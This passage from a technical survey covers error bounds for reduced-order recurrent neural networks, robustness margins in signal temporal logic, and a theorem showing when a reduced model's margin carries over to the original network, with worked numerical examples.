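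Contraction is easiest to guarantee during training. Recurrent equilibrium networks, the class that Shakib studies, can be parameterized so that every choice of parameters yields a contracting network, so ordinary gradient descent keeps the network contracting. If a network is trained without such a constraint, the tests for contraction may fail.

### What published reductions prove

Contraction gives λ, but a proof also needs η, a bound on the size of the one-step difference f(P(z), u) − P(f̂(z, u)) for every state z and input u under consideration. An estimate of η from samples holds only with some probability. The one-step difference is a function of z and u without loops, so methods for comparing feedforward networks apply to it.

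Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, define precision for two feedforward networks as the largest difference between their outputs over a set of inputs. To compute it, they merge the networks into one that runs both in parallel on the same input and subtracts their outputs in a final layer. They pad the shallower network with layers that leave values unchanged. A reachability tool then computes a set that contains every output difference, and the largest element of that set gives the error bound ε.

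They tested the method on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft that uses 45 networks with six hidden layers of 50 units each. For 27 of these they trained a compressed version with two hidden layers of 10 units, enlarged the unsafe region by ε, and checked whether the compressed network's outputs avoided it. This proved 18 of the original networks safe and left nine undecided. Verifying those nine originals directly showed that six were safe and three unsafe. Of the 24 safe networks, the method proved safe every one with ε up to 0.0254 and none with ε of 0.0369 or more.

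Checking the compressed networks first settles 18 of the 27 cases but saves only about a fifth of the verification time. Verifying all 27 originals took about 2,238 seconds, and about 1,792 of those went to the nine cases that the compressed networks leave undecided. These nine must be checked again on the originals, in addition to the roughly 13 seconds spent checking the compressed networks. Computing ε also takes time because the merged network contains the original, and the comparison does not list that time separately. It is easier to justify if one ε serves for many properties.

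For a recurrent network, the same construction could bound η. It could instead bound the output difference directly over a fixed number of steps by treating each step as a layer. The direct approach doesn't need λ, but the merged network grows with the number of steps.

Another approach accounts for the error when designing the small network. In *Reduced-Order Neural Network Synthesis with Robustness Guarantees*, Drummond, Turner and Duncan (2021) choose the network's weights by solving a convex optimization problem that minimizes a proven bound on the worst-case error over a box of inputs. They work with feedforward networks but state that the method extends to recurrent ones.

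Prabhakar derives a bound from the weights without computing reachable sets. In a δ-bisimulation, units in the same layer can be merged if they have the same activation function, their biases differ by at most δ, and the total weights they receive from each merged group in the previous layer differ by at most δ. In the paper's small example with δ = 0.2, two units that receive weights of 0.8 and 1.0 from the same source are merged. If a layer's inputs have error ε, its outputs have error at most aε + b, where a is the number of units in the previous layer times the largest absolute weight times the activation's Lipschitz constant, and b is proportional to δ.

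The factor across layers is 2a because units that each lie within some distance of their merged unit can lie up to twice that distance from each other, and the next step of the proof uses the larger number. For k layers the bound is b((2a)^k − 1)/(2a − 1). (The printed theorem has (2/a)^k, but the recursion in its proof gives (2a)^k.) This is the accumulation formula with 2a in place of λ and b in place of η. With 50 units per layer and weights up to 0.1, 2a equals 10, and after six layers the bound is about 111,000 times b. Using the actual sum of absolute weights into each unit, instead of the number of units times the largest weight, would tighten the bound. Prabhakar reports no experiments, so it is unclear how often the bound is small enough to use.

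Shakib's method applies directly to recurrent equilibrium networks, each of which consists of a linear dynamical system in a feedback loop with a set of activation functions. It projects the state of the linear part onto a smaller space and leaves the number of activation functions unchanged. One of the two projection matrices comes from the contraction certificate produced during training. He proves that, with this choice, the reduced network has the same guaranteed contraction rate and the same bound on incremental ℓ2 gain as the original. This bound limits how strongly a difference between two input signals affects the difference between the outputs.

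The theorem holds for any reduced dimension, even dimension one, so it cannot imply that the outputs stay close. Shakib assesses closeness by simulation. He reduced a randomly generated network from 100 states to 10 and ran both versions on white-noise inputs for 1,000 steps. In the run he plots, the error is less than a tenth the size of the outputs. Across ten inputs and a range of reduced dimensions, the relative error is typically a few percent. This measure averages over time and inputs, so it does not bound the error at any single step. His algorithm minimizes the error in the linear part, and he leaves a formal link between that error and the output error for future work. He notes that error bounds exist for a simpler continuous-time version of these networks. Turning his reduction into an approximate bisimulation would still require proving a value for η, though the contraction rate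 is already available.

### Energy bounds and peak bounds

Model reduction usually bounds the ℓ2 norm of the output error, and such a bound gives a precision. If the norm is at most E, the error at any one step is also at most E, because no single squared error can exceed the sum of them all. But E usually depends on the energy of the input (the sum of its squares over time), which keeps growing as long as the input continues.

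Suppose a reduction guarantees that the ℓ2 norm of the error is at most 0.01 times that of the input, and the input can be as large as 1 at every step. Over T steps the input's ℓ2 norm can reach √T, so the guaranteed precision is 0.1 for 100 steps and 1 for 10,000 steps. This growth comes from converting the ℓ2 bound into a bound on the peak error. The actual peak error may not grow, but showing that requires a separate argument.

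*A Deep State-Space Model Compression Method using Upper Bound on Output Error* (Sakamoto and Sato, 2025) proves a bound of this type for deep state-space models, which stack linear recurrent layers with simple nonlinear operations between them. It bounds the peak output error over L steps by a weighted sum of the errors in the individual layers. For a single layer, the peak error is at most ‖u‖√(1 + ‖u‖²) times the layer's error, where ‖u‖ is the ℓ2 norm of the layer's input and the layer's error is measured in a norm based on the energy of its response. Errors that pass through later layers are multiplied by further factors that include √L.

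Sakamoto and Sato's experiment used sequences of 4,096 steps and 64-dimensional signals, which make these factors very large. If normalization between layers gives each signal vector a length of 8, the input's ℓ2 norm over the sequence is 512 and the first factor alone is about 262,000. They acknowledge that the bound can be conservative, and use it to decide where to compress. Because the bound gives more weight to errors in early layers, they keep larger states there. At the same number of parameters, this raised test accuracy on a film-review classification task from about 76% to between 81% and 82%. A milder compression removed about 60% of the parameters and left test accuracy at 86.69%, against 86.66% for the original model. These accuracy figures don't provide a usable ε for verification.

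### Bounds that hold only in a region

Values of λ and η that cover the entire state space are often too large or infinite. Many reduced models approximate the dynamics only around a particular state. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025), for example, uses polynomials in a few variables to describe a trained network's slow dynamics near a steady state. The expansion is accurate only on a limited domain. If the dynamics are not smooth enough, adding higher-order terms may not improve accuracy, even on a smaller domain.

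If λ and η hold only in a region K, the accumulation formula applies only while the network's state x(t) and the matching state P(z(t)) are both in K, so one has to prove that the runs stay there. Sometimes this follows directly from the equations. For example, a tanh network's state lies in the box with coordinates between −1 and 1 after its first step. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural KKL Observers* (2026) uses a conserved quantity instead. It studies neural networks that estimate a system's hidden state from measurements, and certifies their errors and Lipschitz constants over a box using a tool that computes guaranteed bounds on network outputs. In one of its examples, the system conserves energy, so every run stays within the range of energies that the initial states allow, and the box encloses all states in that range.

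The reduced model can also be used to prove that the network's state stays in K. Suppose verification shows that P(z(t)) stays inside K at every step and that its distance from the boundary always exceeds the state-error bound. The network's state also starts in K. If it is in K at step t and the error bound holds, the inequality e(t+1) ≤ λe(t) + η applies, so the bound also holds at step t + 1. The network's state is then closer to P(z(t+1)) than the boundary is, so it is still in K. The argument is an induction on t and isn't circular, because each step relies only on the one before. For example, if the error bound is 0.1 and K extends from −1 to 1 in each coordinate, it is enough for every coordinate of P(z(t)) to stay below 0.9 in absolute value.

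A region-by-region bound can handle the three-bit memory. Let λ vary with the step, so that e(t+1) ≤ λ(t)e(t) + η. Suppose, for example, that λ is 0.9 near the stable states, that each pulse sends the state past a saddle, where λ is 1.5 for three steps, and that pulses arrive at least 30 steps apart. With η = 0.01, the state error reaches at most 0.46 just after a pulse and falls back to about 0.12 before the next. The error stays bounded for all time, even though some steps magnify it.

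This calculation requires a limit on the number of steps the state spends near the saddle. A pulse that brings the state almost exactly onto the surface between two memories can leave it near the saddle for a long time, and two nearby states may then settle into different memories. Verification must therefore show that every run of the reduced model passes the saddle quickly and far enough from that surface. The calculation is also unreliable if a fixed-point search reports slow drift as a stable state, because λ is then close to 1 instead of the assumed 0.9.

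### Networks whose outputs affect their inputs

All the bounds so far compare the two systems under the same inputs. When a network controls a machine or receives its own forecasts as input, a small output error changes what it receives next. Suppose a network copies its input to its output, and the reduced model does the same but adds 0.02. Given the same inputs, their outputs differ by 0.02 at every step. If each output becomes the next input, the error grows by 0.02 per step and reaches 1 after 50 steps.

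A loop-gain argument deals with this. Let ε be the precision under equal inputs. Let γ be the loop gain, the largest factor by which a change in the outputs can return to the outputs after it has passed through the environment and the network. Both changes are measured by their peak sizes. Write D for the largest difference between the network's and the reduced model's outputs up to some step when each runs in its own copy of the environment. The difference has two parts. The network would respond differently to the two input sequences, by at most γD, and the network and the reduced model would differ by at most ε on the reduced model's inputs. So D ≤ γD + ε, and if γ < 1,

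D ≤ ε/(1 − γ)

The bound does not depend on the number of steps, so it holds for all time. With ε = 0.02, the bound is 0.04 for γ = 0.5 and 0.2 for γ = 0.9. The argument gives no bound for γ ≥ 1, as in the copying example, where γ = 1 and the error grows without limit.

Alternatively, one can treat the network and its environment as a single system and compute λ for both together. This is straightforward when the environment is a recurrent network or a fixed linear feedback. *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026) shows that recurrent networks of the simple architecture, connected by linear feedback, form one larger network of the same type. Its recurrent weights are A + BFC, where A, B and C collect the weights of the parts and F contains the feedback weights. The larger network must be contracting with these combined weights.

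Suppose a single tanh unit with A = 0.5 and B = C = 1 feeds its output back to its input with weight F. Without feedback, λ = 0.5. With F = 0.3, the combined weight is 0.8, so the unit is still contracting and the state error is at most η/(1 − 0.8) = 5η. The loop-gain formula gives the same bound. The precision under equal inputs is η/(1 − 0.5) = 2η, and a lasting change in the input can change the output by up to twice as much, so γ = 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 and D ≤ 2η/0.4 = 5η. With F = 0.6, the combined weight is 1.1, so the unit magnifies small differences near zero even though it is contracting without feedback.

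## Satisfaction margins in signal and metric temporal logic

The satisfaction margin ρ measures how far the reduced model's outputs are from violating the formula. One needs to know this margin to use the precision ε.

### The recursive definition

Write ρ(φ, t) for the margin of a trace y with respect to the formula φ at time t. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, start from the predicates and work outwards:

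- ρ(h(y) ≥ 0, t) = h(y(t))
- ρ(**not** φ, t) = −ρ(φ, t)
- ρ(φ **and** ψ, t) = min(ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t))
- ρ(φ **or** ψ, t) = max(ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t))
- ρ(**always**[a,b] φ, t) = the infimum of ρ(φ, t′) over all t′ from t + a to t + b
- ρ(**eventually**[a,b] φ, t) = the supremum of ρ(φ, t′) over the same times
- ρ(φ **until**[a,b] ψ, t) = the supremum, over the same times t′, of min(ρ(ψ, t′), inf ρ(φ, t″)), where t″ runs from t up to but not including t′

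Each line has the same form as the definition of truth, with an infimum in place of "for every" and a supremum in place of "there is". Over finitely many steps, these are an ordinary minimum and maximum. For "until", each candidate time t′ gets the smallest margin among its requirements, and the formula's margin is the supremum of these values. "φ implies ψ" means "not φ, or ψ", so its margin is max(−ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t)). The margin of a whole trace is its value at time 0. For a system with many traces, we use the infimum of their margins.

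### A worked example

Suppose the reduced model starts at 1 and multiplies its state by 0.8 at every step, and its output y is the state. The table shows the first five outputs and the values of two predicates, "y is at most 1.2" and "y is at most 0.5".

| step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| output y | 1 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.512 | 0.4096 |
| 1.2 − y | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.688 | 0.7904 |
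| 0.5 − y | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.14 | −0.012 | 0.0904 |

The margin of "always at most 1.2" is the minimum of the second row of values, which is 0.2 at step 0. The output only falls after that, so the margin is also 0.2 for the infinite run.

"At most 0.5 by step k" is the formula eventually[0,k] (0.5 − y ≥ 0). Its margin is the maximum of the last row up to step k, which is −0.14 for k = 2, −0.012 for k = 3 and 0.0904 for k = 4. The model therefore narrowly misses the deadline at step 3 and meets the one at step 4. The negation for k = 3, "the output stays above 0.5 through step 3", has margin 0.012. Requiring both "always at most 1.2" and "at most 0.5 by step 4" gives a margin of min(0.2, 0.0904) = 0.0904.

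These margins cover changes in output values but not in timing. If the model emitted its first output twice and so ran one step late, the margin for k = 4 would drop from 0.0904 to −0.012. Donzé and Maler define a separate margin for shifts in time.

On the same trace, the margin also depends on how "until" is defined. The formula "y is at least 0.5 until y is at most 0.45" has a margin of 0.012, because the second condition holds by 0.0404 at step 4 and the first holds by at least 0.012 at steps 0 to 3. *ScanSTL* (Alcan, 2026) also requires the first condition to hold at the step where the second condition holds. No output is both at least 0.5 and at most 0.45, so under this definition the formula cannot be satisfied, and its margin on this trace is −0.062.

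Smith and Leahy (2026), in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, use a third version of "until", which checks the first condition only from the start of the time window. For "y is at most 0.9 until[3,4] y is at most 0.45", their margin is 0.0404, whereas the definition above gives −0.1 because the output at step 0 already exceeds 0.9. A margin from a software tool is therefore usable only if the tool and the proof use the same definition of "until".

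When a finite recording ends before a time window does, Alcan cuts the window off at the end of the trace. It gives an empty "always" the margin +∞ and an empty "eventually" −∞. On a five-step recording, any formula of the form always[10,20] φ therefore has an infinite margin, even though φ was never checked. To prevent this, the recording has to cover the formula's horizon, the number of steps after the present on which its margin can depend. Madsen, Vaidyanathan and colleagues compute the horizon recursively in *Metrics for Signal Temporal Logic Formulae* (2018). A predicate has horizon 0, and each temporal operator adds the upper end of its window to the horizon of what it contains. If φ is a predicate, eventually[0,600] always[0,300] φ has horizon 900.

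### What the sign proves

If ρ(φ, t) > 0, the trace satisfies φ at time t, and if ρ(φ, t) < 0, it violates φ. The proof follows the recursion:

- For a predicate, h(y(t)) > 0 makes h(y) ≥ 0 true and h(y(t)) < 0 makes it false.
- Negation reverses both the sign and the verdict.
- If the minimum of two margins is positive, both are positive, so both parts of an "and" hold. If it is negative, at least one part fails. "Or" works the same way with the maximum.
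- If an infimum over time is positive, φ has a positive margin at every time in the window, so "always φ" holds. If it is negative, some time has a negative margin, and φ fails there.
- If a supremum over time is positive, some time has a positive margin, so "eventually φ" holds. If it is negative, φ fails at every time in the window.

"Until" is a supremum of such minima, so the same steps cover it.

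A margin of exactly 0 does not determine whether a formula is true. If y = 0, then "y ≥ 0" is true and "not (y ≥ 0)" is false, but both have margin 0. Two traces can also both have margin 0 for the same formula when only one satisfies it. The trace that is 0 forever satisfies "eventually y ≤ 0". The decaying trace above violates it because it never reaches 0, but its margin is also 0 because −0.8ᵗ comes arbitrarily close to 0.

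Papers differ on how to interpret a margin of 0. Donzé and Maler take the verdict from the sign of ρ and count 0 as positive, which is wrong for "not (y ≥ 0)" at y = 0. Madsen and colleagues also count 0 as satisfaction, and acknowledge that a formula and its negation can then both hold. They add that this never matters in practice because numerical precision is limited. Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin (2020), in *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control*, count only positive margins as satisfaction, so at 0 neither the formula nor its negation holds. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, prove only the two implications for nonzero margins. They point out that a distance of 0 puts an output on the boundary of a set but doesn't determine whether the boundary belongs to the set. In a proof, it is safest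 to treat 0 as undecided.

### Margins and the distance to a violation

Donzé and Maler use h(y(t)) as the value of a predicate. Fainekos and Pappas use the same recursion, but their value is the signed distance from y(t) to the set of outputs that satisfy the predicate. If y(t) is in the set, the value is the distance from y(t) to the outputs outside it. Otherwise, it is minus the distance from y(t) to the set.

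Fainekos and Pappas's value and Donzé and Maler's are equal for y − 0.9 ≥ 0. Rewriting the predicate as 10(y − 0.9) ≥ 0 leaves the set of outputs that satisfy it unchanged, so Fainekos and Pappas's value stays the same, but Donzé and Maler's becomes ten times as large. With several outputs, the two values can differ even when h has not been artificially rescaled. Donzé and Maler use the example y₁ + 2y₂ − 2 ≥ 0, for which h equals 2 at y₁ = 2 and y₂ = 1. Lowering both outputs by 2/3 brings h to 0, so the distance to the threshold is 2/3 when measured by the largest change in any single output.

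Donzé and Maler guarantee that if a trace has margin r > 0, every trace on which each predicate function changes by less than r has the same verdict. Converting this into a limit on the change in the outputs requires a Lipschitz constant for each predicate function h.

Fainekos and Pappas's margin ρ is in the units of the output. They define the distance between two traces as the largest output difference at any time, which is the same quantity that ε limits. They prove that |ρ| never exceeds the distance from a trace to the nearest traces with the opposite verdict, so every trace closer than |ρ| to it has the same verdict.

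The proof is again by recursion. Suppose a trace satisfies the formula:

- **Predicate.** The margin equals the true distance, because changing the output at time t is enough to violate the predicate at time t.
- **"And" and "always".** A trace violates "φ and ψ" if it violates either part. The violating traces are the union of two sets, and the distance to a union is the smaller of the two distances. The minimum in the recursion therefore loses nothing. "Always" is the same with one set for each time.
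- **"Or" and "eventually".** A trace violates "φ or ψ" only if it violates both parts, so it has to be in the intersection of two sets. The distance to an intersection is at least the larger of the two distances, but it can be greater still. The maximum in the recursion is therefore a lower bound. "Eventually" is again the same with one set for each time.

The same reasoning applies to violated formulas, with the roles of the operators exchanged. Negation turns one case into the other, so the proof covers both together.

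For "or", the margin can be much smaller than the true distance to violation. In one of Fainekos and Pappas's examples, the output is always 0, and the formula requires it always to be in (−1, 2) or in (−2, 1). The nearest end of each interval is 1 away from the output, so the margin is 1. But the two intervals together cover (−2, 2), so the output has to move by 2 to violate the formula. In another example, the two sets are y ≥ 0 and y ≤ 0. No trace can violate this formula, so the true distance is infinite, but the margin of the zero trace is 0.

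"Until" has the same weakness. Fainekos and Pappas consider "y is in [1, 2] until y is in [0, 1)" on the two-step trace 1, 0.5, and calculate a true distance of 0.5. The recursion gives 0 because the first output is on the boundary of both sets, even though lowering that output slightly would move it from the first set into the second, which satisfies the formula at once.

The margin equals the true distance for satisfied formulas that consist only of predicates, negated predicates, "and" and "always". In the decay example, the margin of 0.2 for "always at most 1.2" is therefore exact. The margin of 0.0904 for the deadline at step 4 is also exact, even though the formula uses "eventually", because outputs at different steps can change independently and the formula becomes false as soon as the output at step 4 rises above 0.5. The gap between the margin and the true distance arises when several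 parts of a formula constrain the same output.

So a large margin proves that no violating trace is near, but when the margin is small, the nearest violating trace may still be far away. Madsen and colleagues state that the margin equals the signed distance for every formula in their setting, but the two-interval example contradicts this even with closed intervals. If a margin is too small to be useful, rewriting the formula may help. Replacing the two intervals with the single condition "y is in (−2, 2)" doubles the margin to 2. Alcan cites work by Jakšić and colleagues that computes a distance that doesn't depend on how the formula is written, using weighted automata whose size can be exponential in the formula's length.

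### Smoothed margins

People who design controllers often search for a trace with a large margin by following gradients. The minimum and maximum are not differentiable everywhere, so many of them use smooth substitutes. A common one replaces the maximum of a₁, …, aₘ by

(1/β) log(e^(βa₁) + … + e^(βaₘ))

and the minimum by the same expression with β replaced by −β. The parameter β > 0 sets the accuracy. The smoothed maximum is too high by at most log(m)/β, and the smoothed minimum is too low by at most the same amount.

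Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin point out that a formula can then have a positive score while being false. To prevent this, they keep the smoothed minimum but replace the maximum by a weighted average of the aᵢ with weights proportional to e^(βaᵢ). An average never exceeds the maximum, so their score never exceeds the true margin, provided one first rewrites the formula so that "not" applies only to predicates. For the decay example with β = 10, the scores are:

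| | at most 0.5 by step 3 | at most 0.5 by step 4 |
|---|---|---|
| exact margin | −0.012 | 0.090 |
| log-sum-exp | 0.017 | 0.130 |
| Gilpin and colleagues | −0.053 | 0.044 |

The log-sum-exp score for step 3 is positive even though the output misses the deadline. Subtracting the largest possible error from the score gives a valid lower bound on the margin. For step 4 this bound is 0.130 − log(5)/10 = −0.031, which is too low to show that the output meets the deadline. With β = 50 the score is 0.091 and the bound rises to 0.058.

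In nested formulas, the errors add up. For always[0,99] eventually[0,9] φ with β = 10, where φ is a predicate, the ten-step maximum can be too high by up to 0.23, and the hundred-step minimum can be too low by up to 0.46. The true margin therefore lies between the score minus 0.23 and the score plus 0.46. *Smooth Robustness Measures for Symbolic Control Via Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) gives rules for calculating such an error interval for a whole formula.

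A positive value of the score defined by Gilpin and colleagues can serve, without correction, as a safety distance wherever the exact margin can. However, a negative value does not prove a violation. For example, with β = 1, the score for the deadline at step 4 is −0.13, although the model meets the deadline.

In *Exact Smooth Reformulations for Trajectory Optimization Under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Han, Verhagen and Tumova (2025) prove that these errors cannot in general be eliminated. The smoothed minimum of two or more numbers is always too low, and the weighted average is too low unless all the numbers are equal. A larger β reduces the error but makes the exponentials grow so quickly that the calculation becomes numerically unstable.

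Han and colleagues avoid smoothing by adding variables to the optimization problem. They replace max(a₁, …, aₘ) ≥ δ with w₁a₁ + … + wₘaₘ ≥ δ, where the new variables wᵢ are non-negative weights that sum to 1. Such weights exist exactly when some aᵢ is at least δ, since all the weight can go on the largest. They replace min(a₁, …, aₘ) ≥ δ with a separate constraint aᵢ ≥ δ for each i. The new constraints are smooth and admit the same traces as the original formula.

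None of this is necessary once the trace is known, because the exact margin can be computed quickly. Alcan evaluates an "until" formula without a time limit at every step of a trace of more than two million samples in under 0.1 milliseconds on a graphics processor. According to *STLCG++* (2025), deep learning practitioners commonly make the smooth approximation more accurate towards the end of the optimization. To compare the margin with ε, one can go further and recompute it for the final trace with the exact minimum and maximum.

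### Averaged margins

The exact margin depends only on the weakest point of a trace. A trace that is close to its limit once has the same margin as one that is equally close all the time. *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Average Space Robustness* (2016) therefore uses the average satisfaction over time. Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, apply averages to "and" and "or" as well. They scale all signals to lie between −1 and 1 and give each predicate a score of half the difference between the signal and its threshold. If all the scores a₁, …, aₘ in an "and" are positive, the combined score is

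((1 + a₁) × … × (1 + aₘ))^(1/m) − 1

If any score is 0 or negative, the combined score is instead the average of all the scores, with positive ones counted as 0. "Always" applies the same rules to scores over time.

Suppose the two parts of an "and" have scores 0 and 1. The second rule gives a combined score of 0, which Mehdipour and colleagues interpret as inconclusive. If the first part's score rises to 0.001, the first rule applies and the combined score jumps to √(1.001 × 2) − 1 ≈ 0.415. Lowering that part's score by 0.002 would then make the formula false, so 0.415 cannot be a safety distance.

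The problem also arises in less extreme cases. If we halve the outputs of the decaying trace and the limit of 1.2 to fit the required range, the lowest predicate score for "always at most 1.2" is 0.05, at step 0, and the averaged score is 0.131. Lowering every predicate score by 0.06, less than half the averaged score, would violate the formula.

Gilpin and colleagues describe this measure as an underestimate of the true margin, which is correct for a satisfied "or" but not for a satisfied "and". The score for a satisfied "or" is the average of the positive scores with the others counted as 0, while the score for a satisfied "and" is at least as large as the smallest individual score.

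Mehdipour and colleagues prove that their score always has the same sign as the ordinary margin, so it gives the right verdict. The score is also higher for traces that satisfy a requirement comfortably at many steps, which is useful when choosing between controllers. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) extends the approach to continuous time, and its soundness theorem likewise covers only the sign.

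## The transfer theorem

If the reduced model satisfies a formula by a large enough margin, the network satisfies it too. The required margin is the precision ε multiplied by the largest factor by which the formula's predicates can magnify a change in the output.

Let y be a trace of the network, ŷ the matching trace of the reduced model, and ρ(φ, y, t) the margin of y for the formula φ at time t. Suppose that

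- d(y(t), ŷ(t)) ≤ ε at every step t, and
- |h(a) − h(b)| ≤ L · d(a, b) for every predicate function h in φ and all outputs a and b.

Then, at every step t,

|ρ(φ, y, t) − ρ(φ, ŷ, t)| ≤ Lε

If the reduced model's margin at time 0 is above Lε, the network's margin is positive, so the network's trace satisfies φ. If the reduced model's margin is below −Lε, the network's margin is negative and its trace violates φ. A reduced-model margin from −Lε to Lε doesn't determine whether the network's trace satisfies φ.

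### The proof

The proof uses the fact that if two lists of numbers aᵢ and bᵢ, finite or infinite, differ by at most c in every position, then their infima differ by at most c, and so do their suprema. For every i, inf a ≤ aᵢ ≤ bᵢ + c, so inf a − c is a lower bound for the bᵢ and cannot exceed inf b. Exchanging the two lists gives the other inequality. The same argument works for suprema, and minima and maxima are special cases.

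The rest is an induction on the formula. Assume that the bound Lε holds for the parts of a formula at every step.

- **Predicate.** The margins are h(y(t)) and h(ŷ(t)), which differ by at most L · d(y(t), ŷ(t)) ≤ Lε.
- **"Not".** Both margins change sign, so the difference between them keeps its size.
- **"And" and "or".** The margin is a minimum or maximum of two numbers, each of which differs between the traces by at most Lε.
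- **"Always" and "eventually".** The margin is an infimum or supremum over a time window, and the two traces have the same window.
- **"Until".** Fix a candidate time t′ for the second condition. The infimum of the first condition's margins before t′ differs by at most Lε. So does the minimum of that infimum and the second condition's margin at t′, and so does the supremum of these minima over all t′.

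Some of these quantities can be infinite. For "until" with t′ = t, the infimum is over an empty set of times, so it equals +∞ for both traces. If the outputs are unbounded, a margin can be −∞ or +∞, but then it has the same value for both traces, so the verdicts agree.

The error does not grow with the size of the formula, because each operator selects among the margins of its parts instead of adding them. For example, Fainekos and Pappas use the requirement that a signal must rise above 10 within two time units of dropping below −10. This formula nests an "eventually" inside an implication inside an "always", but an output error of ε still changes its margin by at most ε.

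*Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-Time Systems* (Das, Monir and colleagues, 2026) proves the same kind of bound for continuous signals and formulas without "until". *Lipschitz Continuity of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Measures* (2023) includes a lemma for "until". The exact definition of "until" makes no difference to the argument, as long as both margins use the same one. *Koopman Temporal Logic and Model Predictive Control of Nonlinear Systems* (Hirose, Mochiyama and Susuki, 2026) also requires the first condition to hold at t′ itself, which adds one more number to the infimum.

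No smaller bound holds in general. If the network's output is always the reduced model's output plus ε, the two margins for "always y ≥ 0.9" differ by exactly ε.

### The decay example with ε = 0.05

Suppose the reduced model's output starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.8 at each step, and the network's output stays within 0.05 of it. This bound holds, for example, if both systems output their state and start from the same value, the network contracts by a factor of 0.8 per step, and the one-step error is at most 0.01, since 0.01/(1 − 0.8) = 0.05.

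The predicate 0.5 − y ≥ 0 has L = 1, so the margin has to exceed 0.05 for the theorem to apply. The reduced model meets "at most 0.5 by step 4" with a margin of 0.0904, so the network also meets it, with a margin of at least 0.0404. As a direct check, the reduced model's output at step 4 is 0.4096, so the network's is at most 0.4596.

With a deadline of step 2, the margin is −0.14, which is below −0.05, so the network certainly misses the deadline. With a deadline of step 3, the margin is −0.012, which is too close to zero to determine whether the network meets it.

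By the theorem, a reduced model is precise enough if its ε is below ρ/L, which is 0.0904 for the deadline at step 4. In related work, Das and colleagues study how large a disturbance to a single system can be before some disturbed run violates the formula. They bound how far a disturbance can push the trace, then use the Lipschitz bound on the margin.

### What breaks without each premise

The outputs must be close at every step on which the formula depends. In the decay example, the reduced model meets the deadline only at step 4. If a network matches it exactly at steps 0 to 3 but is 0.1 higher at step 4, its output there is 0.5096 and it misses the deadline. Errors after step 4 do not matter, because the formula's horizon is 4. An error bound that grows over time can therefore be enough for a formula with a short horizon. With a one-step error of 0.01 and λ = 1, the state error is at most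 0.1 after ten steps and 1 after a hundred. If the output is the state and L = 1, a margin of 0.15 is enough for a deadline at step 10 but not for one at step 100.

The predicates may refer only to outputs whose difference is bounded by ε, so a statement about a hidden unit transfers only if both systems include that unit in their outputs.

Some formulas refer to outputs at two different times, such as "the output never changes by more than 0.35 in one step". The theorem covers them if both systems store their previous output and emit it along with the current one. Each value may be wrong by ε, in opposite directions, so their difference may be wrong by 2ε and L is 2. The largest change in the decay example is 0.2, from 1 to 0.8, which leaves a margin of 0.15. This is more than the 0.1 required for ε = 0.05.

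Without a Lipschitz constant, a tiny change in the output can eliminate a large margin. Let h(y) be 1 when y ≥ 0 and −1 otherwise. At y = 0.001 the margin is 1, but lowering the output by 0.002 changes it to −1. The function h(y) = y expresses the same condition, y ≥ 0, and has L = 1.

The choice of function can decide whether a proof succeeds, even when every candidate has a finite L. "The output is between −3 and 3" can be written as 9 − y² ≥ 0 or as 3 − |y| ≥ 0. If outputs stay between −4 and 4, the squared form has L = 8, so with ε = 0.05 its margin must exceed 0.4. At an output of 2.94, its margin is only 0.356. The other form has L = 1, so its margin of 0.06 at the same output exceeds the required 0.05.

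A formula's L is the largest constant among its predicates, so one badly scaled predicate raises the required margin for all of them. Suppose we combine "always at most 1.2" with "at most 0.5 by step 4" and write the second predicate as 10(0.5 − y) ≥ 0. The margin is min(0.2, 0.904) = 0.2, but L is 10 and the required margin is 0.5, so the proof fails. Dividing the second predicate by 10 lowers the margin to 0.0904 and the required margin to 0.05, so the proof succeeds.

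It is therefore best to scale each predicate to L = 1. The signed distance that Fainekos and Pappas use does this automatically when a norm measures differences between outputs. *Lipschitz Continuity of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Measures* similarly starts from the Euclidean distance to the set where a predicate holds.

L and ε must also use the same norm. For y₁ + 2y₂ − 2 ≥ 0, L is 3 if ε limits the largest error in any single output, because both outputs can be wrong by the full ε at the same time. If ε limits the Euclidean length of the error, L is √5 ≈ 2.24.

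Both systems must receive the same inputs, and the proof about the reduced model must cover every input sequence that the network will receive. If the proof for a reduced model of the three-bit memory covers only pulses at least 30 steps apart, the result applies only to network runs with that minimum spacing, even if ε is valid for all inputs. When the outputs affect later inputs, the loop-gain bound ε/(1 − γ) must replace ε.

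The theorem compares one pair of traces, so a conclusion about all network runs requires a matching reduced-model trace for each run. For example, suppose a network keeps its initial value forever and may start at 0 or 2. If the reduced model starts only at 0, it satisfies "always at most 1" with margin 1 and exactly matches the network's run from 0, but the network's run from 2 violates the formula.

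### All runs and some run

Which system has to match the other depends on whether the claim concerns every run of the network or the existence of one.

| Margins of the reduced model | What must have a match | Conclusion about the network |
|---|---|---|
| above Lε on every trace | every network trace | every run satisfies φ |
| below −Lε on every trace | every network trace | every run violates φ |
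| above Lε on one trace | that trace of the reduced model | some run satisfies φ |
| below −Lε on one trace | that trace of the reduced model | some run violates φ |

The first two rows require the reduced model to approximately simulate the network. The last two require the network to approximately simulate the reduced model, or at least to match the trace in question. An approximate bisimulation is sufficient for all four rows. A bound on the output error under equal inputs is also sufficient if both systems are deterministic and start from fixed states.

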